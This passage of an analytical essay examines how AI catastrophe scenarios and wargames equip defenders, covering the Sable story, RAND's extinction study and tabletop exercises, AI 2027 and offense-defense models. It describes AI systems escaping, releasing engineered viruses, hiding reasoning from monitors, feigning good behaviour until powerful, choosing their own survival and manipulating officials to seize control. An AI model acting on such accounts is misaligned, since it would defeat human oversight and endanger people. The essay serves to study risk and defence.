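Outside the RAND study, the defenders can use AI roughly as good as the attacker's, and in the Sable story, the AI they can use is the attacker itself. So the scenarios mostly differ on whether that AI would serve the defenders and how long they would take to start using it.

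### Asking the attacker for a cure

In SuperSummary's account of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the Sable story begins in the near future, when a company called Galvanic finishes training Sable, an advanced reasoning model. After escaping, Sable releases a virus that spreads easily and seems mild but causes hundreds of rare cancers. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* explains that Sable does this because it knows people will turn to a superintelligence for cures.

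The defenders therefore have something much better than the medicine of 2025. They also respond to the emergency by giving more computing power to the AI that might end it. That is reasonable if nobody knows where the virus came from, but the trick works only while people have no comparable AI to ask instead.

Galvanic's carelessness explains how Sable got out, but not why another company's model couldn't find the cures. Yudkowsky and Soares give three reasons for making the company careless in *Why is Galvanic depicted as being insufficiently careful?*, on the book's website. They think it is realistic, since people used to promise that nobody would be foolish enough to connect a clever AI to the internet. They admit it is also "easier to write". They also argue that a more careful company would slip up eventually, so holding out longer wouldn't matter in the long run.

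Yudkowsky and Soares's third reason contains an assumption about defenders. In their alternative story, everyone is much more paranoid until "a much smarter AI manages to escape much later". The extra years make the attacker smarter, but they would also give everyone else time to secure computers, watch for new diseases and study how AI systems go wrong, with better tools each year. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that none of this would stop an AI so far beyond human ability. They may be right, but they would need to argue separately that attack improves faster than defence.

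The story's timing is also a poor guide to how long defenders would have. *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* calls the story "an especially slow and comprehensible scenario" among the plausible ones. Galvanic could have simply told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and the story could then have jumped from the start of Chapter 7 to the events of Chapter 9. People get months to respond partly because a faster story would have felt implausible to readers.

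They cite the atomic bombing of Hiroshima in 1945 and the release of ChatGPT in 2022 as examples of sudden leaps in real technology. The two examples have opposite implications for defenders. Only the United States had the bomb, because it had developed the weapon in secret, and the Soviet Union didn't test one until four years later. ChatGPT surprised people just as much, but millions of them were using it within weeks. A scenario in which a sudden leap leaves defenders behind therefore needs something like the secrecy of 1945, because surprise alone doesn't keep defenders from getting the technology.

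The video channel AI in Context retold the Sable story in 40 minutes and changed some of the technology to bring Sable closer to existing systems. Its *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains that the book gives Sable several abilities that the strongest models of the time lacked but could plausibly gain within a few years. One is reasoning in strings of numbers instead of words, which would make its thoughts much harder for people to read. The book therefore leaves defenders without a monitor that can read the AI's reasoning in plain English, even before the plot begins. The retelling shows that a writer can tell much the same story with a smaller technological lead, but not that Sable's plan would succeed with one.

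### What would an attacker have to overcome?

Vermeer's team at RAND, a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician, began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered. They then tried to disprove it. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to, and they counted only complete extinction.

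They examined three threats:

- **Nuclear war.** The world has more than 12,000 warheads. Vermeer thinks that setting them all off would be cataclysmic but would probably leave survivors who could rebuild the population.
- **Disease.** A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, when a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. A combination of pathogens could probably come close to 100%, but the AI would still have to reach communities that had cut themselves off.
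- **Deliberate heating of the planet.** Ordinary climate change wouldn't drive people extinct. Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide does, however, and a quantity smaller than the mass of plastic made each year could leave nowhere habitable.

The last of these came closest to refuting the hypothesis. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the RAND report as calling it "a true extinction threat", but says the report found it unclear what AI would add. The researchers couldn't decide whether disease was likely to cause extinction, but they couldn't rule it out.

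In every case the AI would need four things: the aim of causing extinction, control of the relevant physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people while hiding what it was doing, and the ability to keep running after its human maintainers had died. Vermeer's team concluded that an AI missing any one of them would fail.

This list is useful because most catastrophe stories include such things without comment. For example, a writer who has an AI release a plague should also say who keeps the power stations running the next month.

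Vermeer's defenders have very little technology. They survive because there are many of them, they live far apart and some hide. The AI also has to evade international monitoring, but Vermeer mentions no new vaccines, better filters or friendly AI. He recommends better pandemic surveillance, fewer nuclear weapons and restrictions on the gases to improve the odds, but doesn't assume that any of these are already in place. If defences improve before any attack, the study probably understates how hard the attack would be.

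The RAND report is also conservative about the attacker. In the pathogen case, it argues that once enough people had died, "the infrastructure that AI currently depends on" would almost certainly shut down. That is true of current infrastructure, which needs human maintainers, but *AI 2027* gives Consensus-1 time to eliminate that need before it attacks.

The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on such risks, raises two main objections in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025). The first is that RAND gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to three methods. The second is that an AI could win without killing everyone. Germany's bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01% of the Netherlands' 9 million, after which the country surrendered. Once in control, an AI could take as long as it liked to kill everyone else.

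The objection about methods is fair, although one reader replied that RAND had deliberately chosen a narrow question. RAND did consider combinations, noting that a disease might not need to be as lethal if the AI also launched nuclear weapons wherever people survived.

The arithmetic in the Rotterdam example is weaker. Britain lost around 40,000 civilians in the Blitz, a share of its population several times higher, and fought on. Whether a country surrenders depends on what it expects to happen next, which no fixed death rate can capture. But the Observatory is right that the definition of defeat can favour one side as much as the choice of technology can. RAND's defenders win if a few thousand people are alive at the end, even under an AI's rule, so they hardly need any technology. If they have to keep control of their governments, power grids and armies, isolated villages don't help, and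 they need defences that RAND had no reason to study.

The Observatory also objects that RAND requires capable robots to spread a disease, when an AI could hire people to do it or trick them into it. But according to The Sociable's summary of RAND, either human help or robots would be enough. Robots matter more later, after the human helpers have died too.

### Does slow adoption hold attackers back?

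Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to be transformative in the way electricity was, and to arrive about as gradually. They separate progress in AI methods from building useful products, and both from the time people and organisations take to change how they work. Factory owners needed decades to get much out of electricity because they had to redesign whole factories around it. Narayanan and Kapoor predict even slower adoption where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine.

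On this view, the main defences against misuse belong outside the model. A model asked to write a persuasive email doesn't have the information to distinguish marketing from fraud, so training it to refuse won't achieve much. Better protections are email filters, browsers that block malicious sites, secure operating systems and trained staff. The equivalent protections against biological attack are controlling who can buy dangerous materials and screening orders.

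Defenders get AI as well. Narayanan and Kapoor, like Buterin, think that powerful AI tools, such as bug-finders, often favour the defender. They mention that Google has added language models to its "fuzzing" tools, which feed a program odd inputs until something breaks.

The essay doesn't say directly whether attackers adopt AI as slowly as everyone else, but it does describe a way for them to avoid the delay. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that if developers made their models useless for finding bugs, defenders would lose a tool while "motivated adversaries can train their own". This is a good argument against restricting models. But it also means that determined attackers don't have to wait for permission, which causes much of the delay the essay describes.

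The essay's other reasons for delay also apply unevenly to attackers and defenders. A hospital tests a diagnostic tool carefully because a missed infection can kill someone, whereas a criminal who sends a bad phishing email loses nothing and sends another. A gang of six can change its methods in an afternoon, much faster than a hospital with 6,000 staff. But a large state agency that attacks other countries may be as slow as the hospital. Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that organisations depend on unwritten knowledge, and the need for such knowledge would hinder someone trying to learn laboratory skills from a chatbot.

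The essay's reasoning implies that cybercriminals should adopt AI faster than most of their victims, but that people planning physical attacks may have no such advantage. There is little evidence to check this against, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves complain of "a striking dearth of knowledge" about how threat actors use AI.

The essay's optimism is still consistent, because many of the defences it favours bypass the slowest institutions. An email provider can improve its filter for every customer at once, and a software company can run a bug-finder without any hospital having to adopt AI. But the hospital still has to install the resulting patch, and the essay doesn't estimate how long that would take. It also recommends incentives for defenders to adopt AI, which suggests that it doesn't assume all of them will do so unprompted.

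*AI as Normal Technology* also leaves out military AI, on the grounds that it involves classified capabilities and needs a deeper analysis. That is a reasonable limit for an essay, but it excludes some of the attackers with the most money and the least need for a regulator's approval. The essay is therefore not evidence that defenders could handle the drones and missiles of *AI 2027*.

Narayanan and Kapoor treat slow adoption as part of the defence against an AI with harmful aims of its own. Organisations give a system important work only after it has done well at less important work, so one that takes orders absurdly literally would fail early. This is less reassuring about an AI that behaves well until it has enough power to stop. Narayanan and Kapoor call such deception "a mere engineering problem", albeit an important one, and expect advances in AI to improve both deception and its detection.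 That assumption treats the two sides equally, and they also name an advantage for defenders, who can look inside the AI. They concede that how much this helps depends on the system's design and on investment in methods for interpreting it. The AI's makers could therefore lose the advantage by not funding those methods.

### The fastest adopters

The AI Futures Project replies that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious users of AI, when the most aggressive users determine how fast it is adopted. While hospitals hesitated to adopt official prediction tools, doctors started asking ChatGPT about their patients, often without involving the hospital. In one survey, 76% of doctors said they had used it for clinical decisions. The project also cites an untested update that the social network X released to its chatbot, Grok, which then called itself "MechaHitler" for several hours. The company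 briefly withdrew the chatbot, and millions of people went on asking it factual questions after it returned.

The AI Futures Project thinks only three groups of adopters matter much: the AI companies, the government and the military. The companies face little regulation and know how to use their own models, so the usual causes of delay barely affect them. If they reach superintelligence, they can use it to remove obstacles elsewhere, such as by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. The project accepts that robots and factories would take longer.

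This is a strong answer about the AI companies but a less convincing one about defence, because the fastest adopter determines the outcome only where one adopter is enough. One gang with a new hacking tool can do great harm, and one laboratory with a new vaccine design can help everybody. But a hospital network is about as secure as its least careful clinic, and it gains nothing when a network in the next city adopts new defences faster. A doctor who asks a chatbot about a treatment plan also doesn't make the hospital harder to attack.

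Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with the AI Futures Project more about whether powerful institutions will rush to adopt AI than about whether rushing would be dangerous. An AI with its own aims would gain power through rapid adoption by governments and armies, as Agent-5 does in *AI 2027*. Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about adoption too rapid for regulators to intervene in time, but they have seen no examples of it in consequential work.

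Whether fast adoption of AI helps defenders depends on who the attacker is. A bank that installs AI defences in a week is safer from criminals who use AI to break in than one that takes three years, but the slower bank may be better off if the AI itself is the attacker. Writers who worry about both threats need to say which AI the defenders adopt and why they can trust it.

### Resilience as something still to build

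In a November 2026 article, Kapoor and colleagues wrote that they expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available. They still think human and organisational change will limit how fast AI transforms society. The article announces STABL, a non-profit that will study those limits.

They place themselves between two groups. One believes superintelligence will overcome every obstacle, so it pays little attention to institutions. The other treats existing organisations, professions and rules as "fixed points" to which technology must adapt. The second view resembles the static-defender assumption, except that the people who hold it want institutions to stay as they are.

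Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their main example. AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years. Sceptics often end their analysis there, but Kapoor and colleagues want to ask next whether trials could be faster, and scenario writers could do the same. Slow trials do cause asymmetry, because someone who releases an engineered disease in 2030 needs no approval, while a new treatment for it does. But a writer whose story relies on slow trials for several years should explain why regulators don't change the rules while people are dying.

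Most hopeful texts describe defences that work. This one calls resilience "the most neglected component" of the response to AI risks and says it must become central. It urges defenders to adapt but doesn't predict that they will. This is compatible with the 2025 essay's claim that AI often favours defence, since a tool can favour defenders who use it even if most defenders don't.

If capable models are available to everyone, attackers and defenders both have almost no access lag. Defenders still need time to build and install protection, and Kapoor and colleagues give no figures for how long that takes. If, as they assume, capabilities improve quickly and institutions change slowly, a new model might arrive before defenders have finished protecting themselves against the last one. A pessimist could use those premises to write a plausible catastrophe scenario in which the attacker has no secret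 technology.

They also see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with a checkable answer and on open-ended ones. In their own tests, expert reviewers rejected research papers by leading AI agents. Breaking into a computer has a checkable answer, because the intruder either gets in or doesn't, and so does finding the same flaw to fix it. Getting thousands of clinics to install the fix is open-ended, as is running a worldwide conspiracy like Sable's. If the chasm lasts, hackers could have a growing advantage over slow-moving hospitals for some years before any AI could carry out the plot of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

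## What technology do AI wargames give the defending players?

Unlike in a written scenario, the players in a wargame decide what the defenders do, but the designers still choose what tools they have. In RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, players respond to AI agents that are spreading through the world's machines and taking over factories, using roughly the technology that exists when the game is played.

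### Robot Insurgency

Smith and colleagues held four runs over two months, beginning in spring 2025, and RAND published the report that October. They kept the format light so they could repeat it with many kinds of people. Ten to 16 players meet as the National Security Council for two hours without preparation, while a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor.

In the first of two turns, a cyberattack on self-driving cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Intelligence agencies report similar attacks around the world, but nobody knows who is responsible. By the second turn, a week later, investigators have confirmed that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have now spread worldwide, they don't communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

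The designers' instruction is to treat technology as unchanged over the next 12 to 18 months, except where the scenario specifies otherwise. The scenario includes rogue agents but gives the government nothing comparable, which is almost exactly the static-defender assumption.

The game tells players that not much will have changed by the time the story begins, in late 2025 or early 2026. That is less than a year after the first run, and few water companies replace their control systems that quickly. But the designers chose a short horizon because AI is improving so fast, which is in tension with telling players to expect little change.

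The assumption makes more sense in an exercise meant to reveal what players lack, because people notice a tool is missing when they need it. For example, players thought that if China was responsible for an attack, it was an act of war, and the United States should move quickly to deter a further move against Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help to lock down networks. They couldn't do both, so they asked for a faster way to identify the attacker. They would have had little reason to ask if the designers had given them an imaginary AI that could identify the attacker within an hour.

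The players' other requests also follow from having only current tools. In every run they wanted to shut down infected machines selectively, and they recognised that the government would be bad at this. They wanted a private channel to Beijing and backups for systems such as finance, food and health care. Their ideas for striking back at the agents ranged from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. One group realised that the agents had probably compromised the phone networks too, so the government might have no safe way to coordinate any of this.

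In all four runs, some players also argued that defending against AI cyberattacks would probably require AI, which the designers had left out. Other RAND researchers reached a similar view using a different approach. In *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus*, Hodgson, Horton and Malone (2025) recommend building AI into cyber defences and giving government more access to AI and more people who understand it.

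The requests come from a fairly small group. The four runs filled 50 seats, 17 with current or former officials and 33 with analysts from RAND and elsewhere. In one run, nine of the 12 players were junior analysts. The list is best read as what well-informed people think of in two hours, and Smith and colleagues don't present it as exhaustive.

Holding technology fixed also has a drawback for this purpose. Companies will build some of the missing tools to sell, without any government programme, but not others. A software firm has good commercial reasons to develop an AI that finds bugs, but much less reason to pay for hand-operated valves at a water plant. A government with a limited budget would want to know which tools companies will build and which they won't, and players can't easily sort the tools they wish for this way if they have to assume that nothing new arrives.

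### Why Robot Insurgency can't show who would win

Many players said that current capabilities would be insufficient, and that an effective response to a rogue AI might be nearly impossible once it had spread so far. But the designers wrote that spread into the second turn before play began, so even if players spend the first turn isolating every data centre in the country, the agents are still in the factories a week later. The players' comments therefore do not show that the United States would lose to a rogue AI.

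After the second turn, the facilitator asks players to evaluate their earlier decisions, and the exercise ends without a ruling on who won. In some runs, players also "backcast", or work out what the country could have done beforehand to prevent or soften the crisis. The defenders can adapt only in this discussion, after the attack has succeeded.

RAND plans to run the scenario again with stronger defences. Future players might be able to analyse and attribute the attack quickly, or the government might already have invested in protecting infrastructure. A rerun with one assumption changed is called an excursion, and it is a sensible way to test whether that assumption matters.

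The reruns should show whether people with better tools make different decisions. Finding out whether those decisions work is harder, because someone would have to rule on what the tools accomplish against the agents, such as whether backup controls restore the water in Los Angeles before the next attack, and the second turn would have to depend on that ruling. Learning much would also take several runs of each version, since every run has different players and RAND made small changes to the scenario between the first four.

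### The rest of the RAND series

Smith and colleagues describe the instruction to keep technology unchanged as part of the general format, so the other exercises presumably use it too, including Cyber Surprise, which RAND researcher Girven lists in the series. But each scenario can make exceptions, and these determine which side gets new technology. Two Moonshots, for example, concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which on one common definition could do every intellectual task at least as well as a person.

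| Exercise | Runs | New technology in the story | Who has it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | AI agents that spread through networks and control machines | The agents themselves |
| Two Moonshots | 6 | An AI that its makers call AGI | An American company, while China tries to build its own within a year |
| Viral Uplift | 10 | AI that can generate a new virus | The makers of a virus that escapes, while states and other groups race to catch up |

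In the Two Moonshots scenario, the players' own country seems to be ahead. Players first learn that China plans to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announces that it has crossed a threshold it considers AGI and asks the government for support (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*).

Much of the discussion was about whether the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage, which depends partly on the other side's access lag and what the leader could do in the meantime. Players who expected a large advantage wanted an aggressive response that would bypass the government's usual procedures. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of America's lead in return for an understanding with China. The designers left players to estimate the advantage themselves,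 and the advice to the President varied with their estimates. If the scenario had fixed the lag at three years or three weeks, players would have had much less to argue about.

Viral Uplift begins with the accidental release of an AI-generated virus that causes a pandemic. Shenk and colleagues report that players disagreed about whether AI merely multiplies existing biological threats or fundamentally changes them, and about whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people most likely to misuse them.

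Keeping technology fixed is a more serious restriction here than in Robot Insurgency, because a pandemic lasts long enough for defenders to invent things. Covid-19 vaccines went from a published genetic sequence to mass use in about a year. If AI can generate a dangerous virus, researchers would presumably try using similar AI to develop tests and treatments. They might fail, since causing an infection may be easier than curing one, but a designer who rules out new defenses should explain why.

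The 119 players gave the highest priority to better surveillance and early warning. That priority is sound with or without new medical technology, because even a laboratory that could design a vaccine in an afternoon couldn't start until someone had noticed the disease.

### Can the defenders download it too?

In 2026 RAND's European branch used the format in Germany, the Netherlands and France, working with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes one session in each country, with 15 to 20 senior officials playing members of a cabinet.

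Their crisis concerns FlowGPT, a fictional AI model whose developer the government has publicly backed and funded. Criminals are using it for large-scale cyberattacks. The cabinet can pressure the developer, but doing so means admitting that it backed the wrong product. In the second turn, a competitor releases a model with the same capabilities and few safeguards. The new model is open-weight, so anyone can download it and run it on their own computers, and pressuring FlowGPT's developer no longer helps.

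The officials treated the open model mainly as a danger, because governments have trouble monitoring such models or adding safeguards to them. But the published set-up doesn't stop the defenders from using it too. A hospital's security team could download the model as soon as a criminal gang could and look for the same flaws, so this is a rare case in which both sides get the new technology at the same time.

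In the first turn, the officials were frustrated that they had no independent way to evaluate FlowGPT and had to rely on its developer, who had an interest in playing down the risks. An open-weight model would also help here, because a government could run its own tests without asking permission. It would still need people who know how to run them, and the officials thought their governments lacked that expertise.

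Shamir and colleagues report that ideas for protecting infrastructure ranged from restricting access to the AI model to simulating attacks on critical systems. These ideas could easily conflict, because a simulated attack is more useful if the testers have the attackers' model. If the model is already circulating, a legal restriction would restrict hospitals more than criminals. A government could avoid the conflict by licensing defenders to use the model, but it would have to do so quickly.

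Downloading the model wouldn't protect anyone by itself. The officials also found that national agencies had no baseline assessment of which systems were most exposed to AI attacks, so they wouldn't know where to use the model first. The vulnerable systems would then still need repairs. The exercise removes the access lag but not build time or rollout time. A third turn, set three months later, could establish what each country had managed to fix and let the criminals attack whatever was left.

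Defenders' own rules can slow them down even when they have the technology they need. The US Army held a cyber wargame about a war in the Pacific with executives from 14 technology companies. According to Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry*, the Army then began considering whether to let defensive AI agents act with less human supervision, especially in wartime. If a person has to approve each of the defender's steps but the attacker's software acts without approval, the two sides will move at different speeds even with identical agents. A designer who lists only each side's equipment would miss this difference. There are still good reasons to require human approval, since an agent could wrongly disconnect a hospital.

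### Players who build their own technology

In Intelligence Rising, technology can change during play. Typically, four teams represent governments, such as those of the United States and China, and companies developing AI. Players direct research along a technology tree, a chart of inventions and their prerequisites, so a team can't produce a powerful system without first developing what it requires.

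This makes it harder to give one side implausibly advanced technology by accident. It also lets players respond to a rival's progress, and their responses aren't always technological. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) relays the developers' warning that companies generally end up racing, and that they often stress safety to governments but give it a lower priority internally. In the games, governments that think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying its AI.

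That last pattern matters for scenarios in which the side with the best AI simply wins. A government two generations behind in AI still has missiles, and it could fire them at data centres, which are large buildings at known locations. It may be most dangerous just before its weapons stop being effective, because it has a reason to act while they still work. An author who leaves the defenders with old technology should at least consider how they would use it.

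The developers base their conclusions on what facilitators observed over 43 games, and they acknowledge limits in both the game and their study of it. Facilitators are well placed to notice recurring patterns, but their experience can't establish how likely those patterns are in the real world, especially when the facilitators also help decide what happens in the game.

A technology tree has a more specific weakness as a guide to defence, because players can develop only the technologies it includes. If its designers include automated hacking but forget automated patching, teams in all 43 games will find that attack outpaces defence. The choice of teams matters too. If the only teams are governments and AI companies, nobody plays the hospital that has to install the patch, so a facilitator has to decide how long installation takes or ignore the delay.

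### The AI Futures Project's game

In the AI Futures Project's game, the AI becomes more capable from round to round at the pace of *AI 2027*, with each half-hour round covering a few months. Steven Adler's *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* describes an afternoon session with about a dozen people, including one playing the US President, one playing a chief of staff and one representing everyone who works on AI safety.

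Adler played the AI. A dice roll determined its values, and he got an AI that wasn't evil but would choose its own survival over doing what was right for humanity. The game gives the AI abilities that no existing system has, but a human player has half an hour to decide how to use them. Adler points out that a real superintelligence could come up with better plans than his. This limitation favours the defenders and works against the advantage the AI gets from its steep schedule.

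One player has published notes on two versions of this game. In the earlier one, the US government was much more worried about AI, and more competent, than the player expects it to be in reality. It led an international agreement to pause development, and humanity won easily. In the later one, China was the more worried and competent government instead, everyone else behaved roughly as they would in real life, and the AIs won easily.

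China was at a disadvantage because the game began only about nine months before superintelligence and the United States had more computing power and more influence abroad. Even Brazil wouldn't support China's proposal for a pause, because it was afraid to oppose the Americans. One of the game's organisers thought that China could have pushed harder for an early deal and wanted to try again. Two games aren't enough to separate the effects of the late start, the balance of power and the players' caution. By the player's account, though, humanity won in the game where the country with the most leverage wanted to stop, and better defensive technology didn't make the difference.

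The second game also included public access that many scenarios leave out. During one phase, a company kept its best model to itself, and that AI had nearly half of the world's computing power and a large lead over every other AI. During another phase, the public had AIs as advanced as anyone's. According to the same player, the public's AIs didn't change the outcome much, although they might have if there had been a pause.

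A reader of these notes doubted that the game was decentralised enough. The reader thought an AI's goals come largely from the instructions users and companies give it, so the world will contain thousands or millions of equally intelligent AIs with different aims, not between one and four. The organiser replied that the game did have huge numbers of AIs, but that the five largest groups controlled about 90% of the world's computing power, money and access to powerful people. The AIs in OpenAI's data centres, which worked together under nearly the same instructions, made up 20% of all AIs at the start and slightly more than half at one point. The smaller AIs could cause trouble and raise the alarm but had little power.

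The defenders can have a model as good as the attacker's and still be outnumbered, because the five largest groups, if they cooperate, have nine times as much computing power as everyone else combined. That explains why equal access might not save anyone, and it is a better explanation than most written scenarios offer. But it applies only if the five groups work together and the task is one where having more copies helps. Finding proof of a conspiracy, for example, would take only one copy of a public AI, though someone would also have to be willing to listen to it.

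The result is also weak evidence about real public access. The player acknowledged that nobody can play out the aims of millions of separate AIs in an afternoon. The game therefore has to treat most of them as a background crowd, and groups treated this way seldom do anything clever.

The AIs in the second game didn't need new weapons to gain control. Everyone important had come to depend on AI advisers, and the AIs exploited conflicts between people. American companies had tested their models for misconduct, but mainly for flagrant misdeeds, which this AI would have avoided anyway. The player wasn't sure real AIs would be so persuasive. If they aren't, the game made the defenders' position too weak, even though they had the same technology as everyone else.

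A person playing the attacker may also show restraint that a scenario's author might not think of. In another tabletop exercise, every AI was misaligned, and they all refused to improve themselves rapidly because they doubted they could control the resulting superintelligences. Neither a fixed timetable nor a prewritten second turn allows for the possibility that an attacker will slow its own progress because it fears its successors.

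### When AI companies plan for the day after

The exercises at AI companies cover what happens after defence has failed. Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reports that executives expect a large event, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet or even power and water. Many people in the industry told her they expect one within six to 12 months. The cause might be a swarm of AI agents that escapes from a company's internal tests, or a criminal who finds a new use for a model already on the market.

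An exercise that looks six to 12 months ahead can reasonably start from today's defences. But the companies' main concern seems to be politics. Planners assume that Democrats would move fast to shut down AI, and they wonder whether an ageing Congress would understand what it was regulating. Curi writes that the planning is mainly about educating members of Congress. The defenders' technology hardly matters for that purpose, because the exercise can continue only if the attack succeeds.

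The defenders' technology would matter a great deal in an exercise about preventing the attack. Curi reports that most cybersecurity professionals think the danger from freely downloadable models can be countered only with AI. The AI companies are unusually well placed to test this, because they decide who gets their newest models first. They could run the same six-month scenario twice, giving power companies and banks a model on the day of its public release in one run and three months earlier in the other.

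In *The Day After 2*, Sean Lawson (2026) thinks the companies are using an old script from debates about cybersecurity. Someone presents a catastrophe as inevitable, assumes the public will panic, and predicts that Washington will act only afterwards, unless the story frightens it into acting sooner. Journalists then treat serious people's worry as evidence of the threat. In his view, such exercises are "useful fiction" that companies direct at legislators to get policies that benefit themselves. He adds that appeals to fear often backfire and help nobody.

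Curi's reporting supports him about the audience. Executives know regulation has no chance of passing now, but they want to shape the laws politicians will turn to after a disaster. OpenAI describes its exercises as preparation for a variety of circumstances. Both accounts could be true, since a company can rehearse for a crisis and also use the results to lobby.

Lawson agrees that people should prepare for an uncertain future, and he notes that political scientists have been making wargames more systematic. His objection applies less to the RAND exercises, which produce lists of missing capabilities and don't come from a company with AI to sell. RAND funds the work partly with gifts from supporters, including Jaan Tallinn, a philanthropist known for his concern about AI risk, but it says donors have no influence over the findings.

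When a scenario is written to persuade, readers have reason to check what technology the defenders have, though the motive doesn't make the scenario false. Leaving defences at today's level is an easy way to make an attack more frightening, because the author doesn't have to invent anything. A company that sells defensive AI might have the opposite incentive and prefer a story in which its product stops the attack overnight, leaving out the months it would take to install.

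Lawson's best historical example is a 1996 RAND study, *The Day After... in Cyberspace II*, in which Iran launches devastating cyberattacks on its neighbours and the United States. Thirty years later there was a real war with Iran, and Lawson wrote in October 2026 that cyberattacks had so far been Iran's least effective response. This counts against the scenario as a forecast, but it doesn't show whether the designers overestimated what attackers could do or underestimated three decades of improvement in defence. The study was meant to explore how the Pentagon's research agency should invest in computer security, so some of that improvement may even have been what its designers wanted.

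## Can equal technology still favour the attacker?

If attackers and defenders in a scenario get the same AI on the same day, the attackers may still win, because the AI can help more with breaking into a system than with protecting it.

### Copying the attacker's strategy

*The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, makes the most general case that equal tools would be enough. In its example, an AI with its own goals controls 1% of the world's resources, and people with trustworthy AI control the other 99%. The people could split into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the rogue AI. If each group can gain influence as effectively as the AI does, each should end up with about as much influence as the AI, leaving people with 99% of the total. The strategy-stealing assumption is that whatever an unaligned AI could do to shape the long-run future,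 a group of people with similar resources could do something equivalent.

The name "strategy-stealing" comes from game theory. In noughts and crosses, an extra mark on the board never hurts the player who made it. If the second player had a strategy that always won, the first player could make any opening move and then follow that strategy too. Both players can't win, so the second player has no such strategy. The proof works because both players have the same moves available and an extra move does no harm, which isn't the case for a hospital and a ransomware gang.

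Christiano treats the assumption as a reasonable default and lists 11 ways it could fail. Some of them have nothing to do with who has better technology:

| Reason for failure | Is it a technology asymmetry? |
| --- | --- |
| Nobody can build advanced AI that is aligned | Yes, since only the rogue side has an AI that works for it |
| People's values drift over the long term | No |
| People also want to use their resources now | No, the two sides have the same tools but different priorities |
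| An AI can threaten destruction that would harm people more than itself | No, the weapons may be equal but people are more fragile |

Christiano considers the alignment problem the most important of these. It is also the one that matters in the race ending of *AI 2027*, where members of the public can use Agent-5 but have no AI of similar ability that is loyal to them.

Commenters on the post also argued that people may be unable to copy a strategy they can't understand, and that an AI that respects its users' immediate wishes may have to pass up plans that would serve them better later. A rogue AI doesn't need anyone's consent, so it could outperform an identical model that has to keep its users informed and in charge.

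The strategy-stealing argument is also more convincing for gaining resources than for protecting them. An aligned AI can copy a rogue AI's investments and use the profits for different goals. But a hospital can't keep a gang out of its network by breaking into the gang's network. And people who end up with 99% of all future influence could still lose a city before then.

### When both sides get better

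Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, studied what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. One of their models concerns zero days, which are software flaws that attackers know about and defenders don't. An attacker finds some of the flaws in a system, and the defender finds and fixes some. The attacker can use only those that the defender missed. If there are n flaws, the attacker finds each with probability a, and the defender finds and fixes each with probability d, then

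expected number of usable flaws = n × a × (1 − d).

This is Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula in simpler notation. They plot it for ten flaws, but the pattern is the same for any number. With 100 flaws, the attacker can expect 9 usable flaws when both sides have a skill of 0.1, 25 at 0.5, and about 5 at 0.95. Equal progress therefore hurts the defender until each side finds half the flaws, and helps after that. At first the two sides mostly find different flaws, so the attacker can use nearly everything it finds. Later the defender has found almost everything, so the attacker has few flaws left to use.

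Garfinkel and Dafoe call this "OD-scaling", for offensive-then-defensive. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, a paper on organisations that adopt technology slowly, traces it to two facts: an attacker can use any flaw the defender hasn't fixed, and a system that doesn't change has a finite number of flaws.

The benefit can disappear if the defender lags behind. If the attacker's skill is 0.95 while the defender's is still 0.5, the attacker can expect 47.5 usable flaws, almost ten times as many as when both are at 0.95. The next table applies the formula to an invented timeline in which the attacker's skill rises over four years and then levels off, while the defender either keeps pace, follows two years behind, or never improves.

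| Year | Attacker's skill | Usable flaws, no lag | Usable flaws, two-year lag | Usable flaws, static defender |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.1 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 21 | 27 | 27 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 25 | 45 | 45 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 21 | 49 | 63 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 5 | 47.5 | 85.5 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 5 | 28.5 | 85.5 |
| 6 | 0.95 | 5 | 5 | 85.5 |

For the first two years, a static defender does no worse than one with a two-year lag. By year 6, the static defender leaves the attacker 18 times as many flaws as the lagged one. This supports RAND's choice to hold technology fixed in games set 12 to 18 months ahead, at least where defenders are slow, but it counts against any scenario that holds technology fixed over five years.

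The table also shows that a pessimistic scenario can include a defender who improves. A defender who improves at the same rate as the attacker, but two years later, faces about five times the original number of usable flaws in years 2 to 4. An author could set a catastrophe in those years without denying anyone the new technology, but a catastrophe in year 6 would be harder to justify.

### One flaw may be enough

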